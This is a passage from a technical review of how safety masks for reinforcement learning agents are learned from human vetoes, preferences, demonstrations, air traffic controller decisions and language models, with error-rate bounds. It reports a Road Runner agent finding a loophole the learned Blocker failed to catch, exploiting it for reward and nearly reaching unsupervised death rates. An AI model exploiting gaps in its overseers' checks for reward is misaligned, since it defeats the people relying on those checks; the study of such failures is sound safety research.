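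$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{C(a) - C(b)}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs. The table shows three sets of costs and, for each set, the mask that forbids every action with a cost above zero.

| Cost of −30 | Cost of −10 | Cost of 0 | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | −1 | None |
| −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | All three |

All three rows predict that the controller will prefer −30 over −10 in 73 percent of comparisons, and −10 over 0 in 88 percent, so more comparisons can't show which row is right. But if the controller labels −10 safe and 0 unsafe, those two labels fit only the second row.

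The reason for a preference may also be unclear. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that realistic preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. A controller might prefer one turn to another because it is safer or because the detour is shorter.

Demonstrations have a different gap, which is that they don't show why an action is missing. Suppose that in twenty recordings of similar traffic, the controller always turned the aircraft by −30 degrees. A turn of −10 degrees may be missing because it would bring two aircraft too close together, while a turn of +30 degrees may be missing only because this controller likes to pass behind other traffic. If a mask forbids both turns, it treats unusual actions as unsafe.

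*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares ways to train a safety filter for a pendulum that has to stay upright. Two of the methods wrongly labelled some states unsafe. One, an earlier method, created its "unsafe" examples by applying other actions in states the expert had visited, but many of the resulting states lay close to the expert's own safe ones. The other labelled states at the edge of the expert's data as unsafe, but its test for edges also picked out states near the centre.

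### Blocking catastrophes in three games

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play an Atari game and block any catastrophic action before it took effect. They slowed the game down so that the person had time to react. When the person blocked an action, the system carried out a safe one instead and penalized the agent. It also recorded every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action.

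After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions from the game's images. They set its threshold to avoid false permits, accepting more false prohibitions. One way to find such a threshold is to start with a very strict one and relax it until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

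| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | Same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Agent chooses again | One death per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames. The Blocker reduced this by a factor of 50, to about once every 10,000 frames, but at that rate an agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

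The first Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. The game has a loophole that lets a player who dies at the right moment repeat the first level and collect more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looked different from the others, which is probably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

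The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. Retraining the Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Few improvements to a mask take so little work, but the failure would have been hard to predict from a test on the original data. A mask learned from people can look accurate on the states they labelled and still fail to block dangerous actions in other states, and an agent will tend to find those actions if they bring more reward.

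In Pong, the Blocker worked for every agent the researchers tried, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The agents still needed it after mastering the game. One agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept shifting between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in a hundred. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action choice, which suggests the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger.

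A correction at the last moment could prevent any of the three catastrophes, so the person needed no skill at the game. Air traffic control is harder because a controller has to veto an instruction based on its predicted consequences. Two aircraft flying towards each other may need a turn several minutes before they would lose separation.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ as

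$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours.

Collecting examples takes longer as the agent becomes safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ grew to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The researchers expected collection to take at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms.

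Vetoes can make the remaining dangers rarer. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first penalties by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so it never shot at the other two. Waiting for it to do so would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers instead started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the time needed in air traffic control. If a controller takes five seconds to judge each proposed clearance and one in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting 120 unsafe examples takes about 167 hours. The 120 examples were enough only for a simple idea, a zone at the bottom of a screen.

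Saunders and colleagues suggest reducing the labour by using agents that look for catastrophes early, asking people to explain their vetoes, and calling a person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar state. A program that decides when to call a person must not miss any new danger, so it has much the same problem as the Blocker.

### Using less human time

*UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training physical robots, hands more of the supervisor's job to a second agent, which learns when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control. A person remains as a backstop. This saves labour only if the second agent misses few dangers. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and doesn't assume that the person's correction was close to the best action. A mask learner could use vetoes in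 the same way, since it needs a record of what the person stopped, even if the replacement action was poor.

Another approach takes the person out of live operation. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, consider continuous oversight too great a burden. They train a simulator on recordings of past driving. A user drives in it for a few minutes, sometimes unsafely on purpose, then compares pairs of short clips and can give safety as the reason for a choice.

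A user's reason for preferring a clip changes the strength of the preference. With the example weights, training aims for a 75 percent probability of preferring the better clip if both clips are safe, and 100 percent if the other one is unsafe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first target corresponds to a difference in total reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, while the second pushes the difference up without limit. In experiments with real users on a car-racing game, including these reasons could make driving significantly safer, though it sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety. The method still produces a reward model, which discourages unsafe actions without forbidding them. For a mask, the users' judgements that particular clips were unsafe would be more useful than the rewards the program derives from them.

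Li, Ruan and Geng do use such judgements to set a threshold. Their method learns from preferences between pairs of trajectories and from a label marking each trajectory as safe or unsafe. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that is exactly at the limit and has zero cost. This supplies the zero point missing from the heading example.

They found that this wasn't enough. The standard model tends to learn a symmetrical distribution of costs, but real costs often have a long tail, because a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. As a result, the model underestimates the average cost. They therefore train the model to assign unsafe trajectories costs above a positive margin $\delta$, rather than merely above zero. The table shows results for two simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a target or press a button without hitting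 obstacles.

| Source of the constraint | Target task, reward | Cost (limit 20) | Button task, reward | Cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Preferences and labels with margin | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Standard preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| RLSF, an earlier method | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard model was too permissive, while RLSF was so cautious that the robot achieved little. The margin brought the cost close to the limit in both tasks, but raising the margin from 1 to 2 made the agent too cautious. The method also assumes that people's judgements are correct and consistent, although in Road Runner, correcting a few labels changed the death rate by a factor of 20. It learns a limit on average cost, but a mask would need a judgement on each action, which a label on a whole trajectory doesn't provide.

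Stronger guarantees can require far more feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines preferences with absolute judgements of harmlessness and requires every policy used in training to satisfy the constraints. The leading term in the number of human judgements it needs grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies this term by 256.

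### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

If we know what an expert was trying to achieve, we can use demonstrations to distinguish unsafe actions from merely unusual ones. Suppose an air traffic controller wants to keep routes short but turns an aircraft away from its direct route. The direct route would have been shorter, so something presumably ruled it out. A mirror-image turn would have made the route just as long, so the fact that the controller didn't choose it is no evidence that it was unsafe.

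*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions and predicts the result, including an estimate of later reward, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe action. If a changed version scores better than the original, the algorithm treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Finally, it trains a network to separate these examples from the demonstrations.

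The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour earns the most reward the constraints allow. If a changed version would earn more, it must break a constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert could have followed it and done better. The proof doesn't identify which step.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden region the program learned and the true one averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, which also learned from behaviour that could include violations, reached 0.43. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with ICSDICE. One four-legged robot still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82. Zhang and colleagues call the result a feasibility mask, but in the robot tasks they used it to remove bad examples from the training data, not to block actions as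 the robot ran.

The method depends on knowing the reward and on the expert being close to optimal. In a simpler version, people supply the form of the constraint and the program estimates one unknown number. With the true boundary at −3.0, the estimate was −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well. The second estimate would forbid a strip of safe ground.

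*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies the learned region as the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. A shield computes the same set by working backwards from failure. This set would suit a safety mask, but it depends on how quickly the system can turn or stop, so a region learned from one type of aircraft might be wrong for another.

Other work tries to make better use of demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces how many demonstrations an expert has to give by choosing start and goal points where a demonstration would provide the most information about the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead combines expected reward and safety in a single value for each action. This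 may produce a good policy, but it gives people no separate list of forbidden actions to check.

### Learning controllers' choices

Researchers have already trained models on the decisions of air traffic controllers, mainly so that controllers will accept a machine's advice. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, Guleria, Tran and colleagues recorded two controllers resolving conflicts in a simulated sector near Singapore. One resolved 612 conflicts and the other 571. Each conflict involved two aircraft, and the controllers could only turn them. The model predicted which aircraft the controller would turn, when and by how much, how far the aircraft would deviate from its route, and where it would rejoin.

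The model chose the right aircraft in 95.1 percent of cases for controller A and 93.7 percent for controller B. Always guessing each controller's more common choice would have been right in 71 and 57 percent of cases, respectively. But all the conflicts came from the same five crossing points, so the study doesn't show how well the model would handle a new kind of conflict.

Controller A usually turned the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point, on average 6.6 minutes before separation would have been lost. Controller B more often turned the nearer aircraft, and did so earlier, on average 8.7 minutes before. Both controllers kept the aircraft well apart, but a mask that forbade whatever A rarely did would have blocked many of B's solutions.

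The controllers' average separations were 8.5 and 8.8 nautical miles, compared with a required minimum of 5. If the reward in Zhang and colleagues' method counted only the length of the route, the program would wrongly treat a turn that left 7 miles of separation as forbidden, because that turn would be shorter than the one the controller chose. To avoid this, the reward would have to include the controllers' preference for a buffer, which nobody has measured directly.

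*Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024) later used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce a person's recorded decisions, in a study with eight controllers. The controllers again had distinct styles, especially in the direction and size of their turns. When they later had to choose between solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategy in more than 70 percent of scenarios. They picked something else in the rest, so a controller's habits don't show everything that controller will accept.

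The EU-funded MAHALO project tested personalised advice in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 controllers took part, of whom 32 provided usable data. Each first resolved 36 conflicts (six scenarios repeated six times). Several weeks later, they received advice from three sources: a model of their own preferences, a model of the group's, and an optimised model that did not use controllers' preferences.

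The results were mixed. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice and changed its planned separation by an average of 0.5 miles, compared with 1.6 miles for the personal advice, which was meant to match their own preferences. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred both the personal and the optimised advice to the group's, and in the other they liked the optimised advice least. The distance between aircraft seems to explain part of this. The optimised model's target was about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers tended to respond better when the target was close to their own.

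The personal models were also weak. Six examples per scenario were too few to train them, so the researchers instead built them by looking for patterns in each controller's decisions. Most controllers were inconsistent. When they faced the same conflict again, they varied which aircraft they turned, which direction they turned it and how far apart they kept the two aircraft. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give guidelines based on the project in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They call for much more data on each person and advise against systems that only mimic controllers.

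### From preferred solutions to a mask

These air traffic studies trained models to predict which solution a controller would prefer. A mask has to identify every solution a controller should not use, and none of the studies trained one. The closest data come from MAHALO's Swedish trial, where controllers could reject the advice, whereas the Italian trial had no reject button. But rejecting the advice was how a controller could turn the other aircraft instead, so a rejection might reflect a preference rather than a safety concern.

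To learn a mask, researchers would have to show controllers clearances they would not have chosen and ask whether each is unsafe, safe but not their choice, or acceptable. The mask should prohibit only those judged unsafe. The simulator would also have to generate bad clearances deliberately, since controllers rarely choose them. A classifier trained on the answers could then check every available clearance, with a fallback action for when it rejects them all. The proposal to use human feedback in MAF-Net's mask would need data of this kind.

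Researchers would also have to decide what to do when controllers disagree. Suppose five controllers judge each clearance independently, and each rejects 90 percent of unsafe clearances and 5 percent of acceptable ones.

| Rule | Unsafe clearances permitted | Acceptable clearances forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| One veto is enough | 0.001% | 23% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If any single controller can forbid a clearance, the mask blocks almost a quarter of the acceptable ones, which could leave an aircraft in heavy traffic with no permitted action. A majority vote lets through nearly one unsafe clearance in a hundred. Controllers with the same training may also overlook the same dangers, so both rules could permit more unsafe clearances than the table suggests.

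Controllers could skip any clearance that a program can already reject under the 5-mile minimum. This would save a lot of work, but controllers are most likely to disagree about the remaining cases, such as a clearance that leaves too little room for a pilot's slow response.

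## The case for drawing the mask from a language model

Experts have written down much of what they know in manuals, textbooks and accident reports. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a vast amount of such writing. The argument for using one to produce a mask is that it already holds much of the knowledge that people would otherwise have to turn into rules or labels.

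*LMPriors* (2022) describes an early test in which a robot in a small grid world has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. The reward carries no penalty for entering the water, so an agent that learns only from reward has no reason to avoid it. The researchers told a language model that the robot isn't waterproof and how close it was to the water. The model rated proposed moves as good, neutral or bad. To turn these ratings into a mask, a program would only have to forbid the moves rated bad.

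People still supplied the fact about the robot and the distance to the water, and the model supplied the common sense that connects them.

### Code, live judgements and rough policies

A language model can write the mask as code before training, judge actions while the agent runs, or write a rough policy that the agent must stay close to. These uses differ most in speed. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* that a fairly small model took about 0.2 seconds to produce a short answer for one drone. At that speed, judging one action per step would add about 56 hours to a million-step training run.

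If an aircraft has 200 possible clearances, judging them one at a time would take 40 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 400 knots, get almost 9 nautical miles closer. A single prompt could cover all 200 clearances, but a longer answer takes longer to produce.

| | Mask code | Live judgements | Rough policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the language model runs | Before training | At every decision | Before training |
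| Delay per decision | Negligible | A fraction of a second or more per answer | Negligible |
| What people can check | Every line of the code | A sample of the answers | The code and videos of the policy |
| Typical error | A wrong condition, repeated every time it applies | An answer that changes with the wording | A ban on good actions far from the policy |

An advantage of live judgement is that the prompt can include circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the code, such as a pilot reporting a sick passenger. It also suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as dialogue, where a wrong prohibition may only make a reply clumsy. In *Semantic-Aware Action Space Compression via LLM-DRL Synergy*, Zhao, Niu and colleagues use a language model to assess which actions are feasible in a conversation and prune the others, so that a reinforcement learning agent has fewer to explore.

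### CAMEL and the fading limit

In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) used rough policies to help simulated robots with one leg (Hopper), two legs (Walker2d) and four legs (Ant) learn to move. At each time step, the agent sets the torque on every joint.

The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 a prompt describing the robot's body, its observations, its possible actions and the task. Gemini responded with a short Python function that calculates torques from the observations using fixed numbers. It wrote five such policies for each robot, and the researchers ran each one for one episode.

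Human experts then watched the videos and picked one policy per robot rather than relying on the score, because a Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000 points. The Hopper policy they chose scored only 408, but it kept hopping.

Next, a program limits the agent to torques close to those of the chosen policy $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s) - 0.3 \;\le\; a \;\le\; \pi_{\text{LLM}}(s) + 0.3.$$

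Torques run from −1 to 1, so the agent can use about 30 percent of the range for each joint. Hopper has three joints, which leaves $0.3^3$, or 2.7 percent, of all combinations. The agent's network receives the two bounds as extra inputs and outputs a position between them. (The published formula takes an output between 0 and 1, which would reach only the upper half of the permitted range. An output between −1 and 1 would cover all of it, so this is presumably a misprint.)

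Finally, the limit fades. At step $t$ of a training run with $T$ steps, it applies with probability

$$\epsilon_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{0.2\,T},\; 0\right).$$

A tenth of the way through training, the limit applies at about half the steps, and the agent can use the full range at the others. After a fifth of training, the limit no longer applies.

The researchers compared CAMEL with TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, and with limits drawn around the actions of fully trained expert policies. They trained ten agents with each method and tested them without any limits on their actions.

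| Robot | Score of the chosen policy | Score of the expert policy | Result of training with CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 408 | 3,245 | Between TD3 and expert limits |
| Walker2d | 225 | 3,965 | Close to TD3 |
| Ant | 382 | 5,241 | Close to expert limits |

The policies for Ant and Walker2d scored about equally badly, at 7 and 6 percent of the expert's score. But the Ant policy walked fast in random directions, while the Walker2d policy stood or tilted. A rough policy apparently helps if it shows the agent the right kind of movement, even if it does the task badly.

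Fading the limits also protects the agent from bad advice. When the researchers set the limits around random actions, CAMEL's agents still ended up performing about as well as ordinary ones. Agents failed to learn when the random limits never faded and their networks didn't receive those limits as input. When expert limits never faded, agents came to depend on them entirely, much like the masked agents described earlier.

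A limit that disappears after a fifth of training cannot be a lasting safety barrier. Even while the limit applies, the random noise that CAMEL adds afterwards can push the action out of the permitted range. The range also does not depend on which actions would cause harm. Applied to heading changes between −30 and +30 degrees, the same limit would permit turns within 9 degrees of the suggested one. If the language model suggested +10 when there was traffic on the right, the agent could turn only between +1 and +19 degrees, so it could not turn left. This would waste some training time in a simulator but could force a collision in real traffic.

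### Masks and rewards from a behaviour tree

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, had ChatGPT-5 design the mask and the reward together. They used a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks that a program works through in a fixed order at every step. Their template divides a task into a sequence of subtasks. For each subtask, the language model fills in four things:

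- a condition that is true when the subtask is complete
- a condition that is true when the agent is near the relevant object
- the actions permitted on the way to the object
- the actions permitted once the agent is there

In one task, the agent must fetch a key from one of six rooms, open a locked door and reach a goal. ChatGPT-5 divided this into opening the door of the key's room, picking up the key, opening the locked door and going to the goal. On the way to the first door, the mask permits turning left, turning right and moving forward. Next to the door, it replaces moving forward with "toggle", the action that opens doors.

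The program goes through the subtasks in order and applies the mask for the first unfinished one. The agent gains reward when a subtask's condition becomes true and loses reward when it becomes false again. If the agent drops the key on its way to the locked door, the condition for having the key becomes false, so the agent loses reward and the mask switches back to the actions for finding and picking up the key.

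A program called an SMT solver then tests the conditions by searching a logical model of the environment for a sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement. One requirement is that the agent can't finish the task without having completed every subtask. Another is that the agent must be near an object just before it completes the subtask involving that object. The solver also looks for runs in which a condition is never true, to rule out conditions that are always satisfied.

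When a check fails, the program sends the language model a description of the failure and a request to correct it. For example, ChatGPT-5 first defined the door subtask as complete when the door's state was "open". But an agent standing in the doorway hides the door, so the condition would have become false as the agent walked through. The solver found the problem, and ChatGPT-5 added the hidden state to the condition.

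The solver checked only sequences of 25 steps, although an episode of the key task can last 190. More importantly, it checked the conditions for switching between masks but not the masks themselves. If ChatGPT-5 had left "toggle" off the list of permitted actions for opening the door, the conditions could still have passed every check, but the agent would never have got through. Another requirement, that the agent can finish the task using only permitted actions, would catch this error.

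In the key task, agents with the mask succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on average, compared with at most 70 percent for agents without it. Agents that received a reward only for finishing the whole task almost never succeeded. But when a robot arm had to move a block to one of two targets, agents with the same rewards but no mask sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the mask ruling out better solutions, though the results overlapped across the four training runs.

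They also transferred agents from a grid world to a more realistic drone simulator. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes. In the version with random failures, the agent could drop an object it had picked up.

| Training method | No random failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing the task | 0% | 0% |
| One reward per subtask, never withdrawn | 5% | 57% |
| Behaviour-tree rewards, no mask | 94% | 45% |
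| Behaviour-tree rewards and mask | 97% | 94% |

The mask seems to matter much more when there are random failures. But the agents with one reward per subtask did far better with random failures than without them, though failures should make the task harder. Luck in training may therefore account for some of these differences, including part of the gap between 45 and 94 percent.

### Pruning and repairing unsafe actions

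The masks from behaviour trees keep an agent focused on its current subtask and do not refer to harm. Pang and colleagues suggest a language model as one possible replacement for MAF-Net's written rules. They cite *Knowing What Not to Do* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as pruning actions that are unsafe in particular states. That study tested a method called eSpark on inventory management and traffic lights.

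eSpark beat the multi-agent learning algorithm it was combined with in all 15 scenarios, by an average of 34.4 percent in inventory management and 9.9 percent in traffic light control. With more than 500 agents, the improvement was 29.7 percent. The size of that test is encouraging, because computing a shield becomes impractical with far fewer agents. However, these figures measure performance. Ordering too much stock is wasteful, not dangerous, so the inventory results support using a language model for a mask based on good sense. They are weak evidence that it can recognise unsafe actions.

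In a smaller study that measured safety directly, *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained an agent to control a cleaning robot that has to manage its battery and avoid collisions. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event from a model of the environment, to find the states in which the agent's next action could lead directly to a violation. For each of these states, GPT-4 Turbo explained the mistake and proposed another action. They made the agent take the new action and recalculated the probabilities.

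The language model received a description of the environment either in plain English or in the formal code that the model checker uses. The baseline replaced each bad action with the agent's own second choice. The table shows the probability of each violation.

| Violation | Original agent | Plain English | Formal code | Agent's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 60.3% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 66.0% |
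| Charging at the wrong time | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Idling wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The language model did better than the second-choice rule only at saving energy. With a description written for that problem, the probability of running out of energy fell further, to 26.5 percent. The method changes only the last action before a violation, which may be too late, as with the car approaching the cliff.

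Recalculating the probabilities showed that the actions the language model proposed from the formal code more than doubled the chance of idling wrongly, so a designer would know to reject them. But the model checker needs a model of the environment, and a program with such a model could compute a shield without a language model. The language model then contributes only its explanations. Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 of these for the energy problem and judged about three quarters to be correct.

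### When the agent is a language model

In Verbalized Action Masking (*VAM*), the language model is the agent rather than the source of the mask. It plays chess, choosing from the moves listed in its prompt. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and a chess engine scores them.

The list is meant to make the agent explore. The training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are the same move, they all get the same score and the agent learns nothing. The program therefore removes the legal moves the agent has already tried, even good ones, and prompts it again until it finds the best move or reaches the round limit.

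A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the shrinking lists solved more chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without them. But the list is only text in a prompt, so the agent can still name a move that isn't on it and incur the penalty described earlier.

### Language models for keeping aircraft apart

Sharifi and colleagues used a language model as an agent to control small delivery drones in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. At each step, the model reads a description of a drone's situation and tells the drone to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. The researchers adapted Qwen-Math-7B, a model designed for mathematics, in two ways. One version learned to copy labelled examples. The other produced several answers to each prompt and learned from rewards based on how those answers compared with the labels.

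They tested each version in three traffic scenarios with ten episodes each. In every episode, the language model controlled ten drones, and written rules controlled the others. The table gives the percentage of the ten drones that finished without a near mid-air collision, followed by the number of near mid-air collisions per episode.

| Scenario | Original model | Copying examples | Learning from rewards |
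|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% / 3.5 | 77% / 1.0 | 57% / 1.7 |
| B | 20% / 3.4 | 62% / 1.9 | 27% / 3.0 |
| C | 5% / 4.0 | 52% / 1.9 | 42% / 2.3 |

These results count against the view that the knowledge is already in the model. On a separate set of examples, the original model chose the labelled action 27 percent of the time, with answers that named no action counted as wrong. Guessing among the three actions would be right 33 percent of the time. The version trained to copy examples reached 88 percent, but its labels came from if-then rules that people had written, so it had learned to imitate a rule-based program that could have controlled the drones itself. Sharifi and colleagues leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work, so it's unclear whether the language model added anything.

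Xue, Verma and colleagues, a group of NASA researchers and interns, also used BlueSky. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, they trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to steer one aircraft past five others. The model either keeps the aircraft's heading or turns it 22.5 or 45 degrees to either side. A separate program detects conflicts and calls the model only when it finds one.

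| Agent | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Untrained neural network | 64.3% |
| GPT-2 before training on the task | 65.9% |
| Trained neural network | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 after training on the task | 94.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the deconfliction agent's improvement as 65.9 to 96.1 percent, but the 96.1 percent figure belongs to the ordinary neural network, and GPT-2 improved to 94.8 percent. Before training, GPT-2 did about as well as a network that chose turns almost at random, so its general knowledge of language gave it no clear advantage. It needed fewer training episodes than the ordinary network (about 20,000 versus 100,000), but its performance got worse with further training. It also made more unnecessary turns.

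Neither study produces a mask, since the language model picks one action without evaluating the others. Sharifi and colleagues mention other work that comes closer to a mask, in which a conventional solver generates solutions to a conflict and a language model only filters or ranks them. The solver handles separation, and the language model applies controllers' preferences.

### Invented rules, wording and review

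Both aircraft studies used small models, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. The poor results before training are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would judge a clearance, but they show that a designer has to measure a model's knowledge of the task before relying on it.

A stronger model can still state a wrong rule convincingly. For example, it could apply an American separation minimum in British airspace, or a rule from an edition of the controllers' manual that is no longer in force. Putting the current manual in the prompt should help, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. In another part of the NASA study, language models translated controllers' instructions into BlueSky commands with access to the simulator's documentation. A single model was right 43 percent of the time. Splitting the work between several models raised this to 71 percent, which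 is still far too low for a mask.

The wording of the prompt is another source of error. For the cleaning robot, the more specific description made a large difference with the same language model and agent. Sharifi and colleagues warn that a prompt that differs from the training format can make a model partly revert to its earlier behaviour. With a live mask, this problem can arise at every decision. If the model writes code instead, the wording matters only when the code is written, and the designers can generate several versions and compare them, as in CAMEL.

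*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an agent inherits the biases and limitations of the model that guides it, and that the model can't investigate the environment by itself. One remedy the survey proposes is to attach testing modules that run code to check whether an action is safe and feasible. The behaviour-tree study supports this approach, since its solver caught errors that ChatGPT-5 could then correct. But tests find only the kinds of error they were written to find, and that study had no test for the lists of permitted actions.

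Human review has a similar gap. A controller checking a generated rule against the manual can easily spot a separation minimum of 3 miles that should be 5, but a missing rule is harder to notice. Watching videos worked for choosing a hopping policy, but it would be a weak test of an aircraft mask, because a mask that permits a dangerous action may not cause trouble until an unusual combination of traffic occurs. Neither CAMEL nor the behaviour-tree study measured whether reviewing the language model's work took less time than writing the rules from scratch.

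For aircraft, generated code is the most promising of the three uses. It adds almost no delay, and controllers can examine it and test it on thousands of simulated conflicts before any agent trains with it. Live judgement is better suited to adding caution in unusual circumstances, such as requiring more than the minimum separation when a pilot reports a problem. The system still needs a time limit for the answer and a safe default if it arrives late.

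## Mask errors, how to bound them, and what approval requires

The source of a mask affects which errors it tends to make, and what evidence can show that those errors are rare.

| Source | Typical false permit | Typical false prohibition | Evidence on the error rate | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A danger that no rule covers | A rule of thumb that no longer fits | Tests | Every rule, but not the missing ones |
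| Model | Behaviour missing from the model | Protection against events that never happen | Proof, if the model is right | The requirement and the model |
| Experience | An action the agent never tried | A failure generalised too far | Tests, or proofs with strong assumptions | The recorded failures |
| Human feedback | A situation unlike the labelled ones | A safe action that people rarely take | Tests | The labels and a sample of verdicts |
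| Language model | A missing or wrong condition | A wrong condition | Tests | Generated code, or a sample of live answers |

Some designs make only one kind of error. Shperberg and colleagues suggest storing a large table of catastrophes in a Bloom filter, a data structure that saves memory by allowing some false matches. The filter never misses a recorded catastrophe but sometimes matches a safe action, so the only errors it adds are false prohibitions.

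### Counting errors in tests

Suppose a mask gives the wrong answer with probability $p$ on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of $n$ tests without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A bound of 0.1 percent therefore requires about 3,000 tests with no errors. With one error the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so a test plan that allows one error needs about 4,700 tests for the same bound.

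Tests for false permits have to use unsafe actions, which may be hard to find. If one proposed clearance in 1,000 is unsafe and a controller takes five seconds to judge each, as in the earlier estimate, finding 3,000 unsafe clearances takes about 4,200 hours. A simulator can generate unsafe clearances much faster, but the bound then applies only to the simulator's mix of dangers. If most are head-on conflicts, 3,000 correct answers are weak evidence about how the mask handles one aircraft catching up with another. Results also depend on the test conditions. For example, MAF-Net's success rate fell from 99 to 75 percent under heavy position noise.

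Small error rates add up over a flight. With a decision every 12 seconds, as in MAF-Net, a 30-minute flight has 150 steps. If an agent takes a falsely permitted action at 0.1 percent of steps, independently, the chance of at least one during the flight is

$$1 - 0.999^{150} \approx 14\%.$$

To bring this down to 1 percent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.0067 percent. Showing that would take about 45,000 independent steps without an error.

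This rate per step differs from the share of unsafe actions that the mask misses, because it also depends on how often the agent would choose an unsafe action. Suppose an agent would choose one at one step in ten without a mask. A mask that misses 0.1 percent of unsafe actions would then let one through at roughly 0.01 percent of steps, which makes the chance per flight about 1.5 percent.

### Optimisation against mask errors

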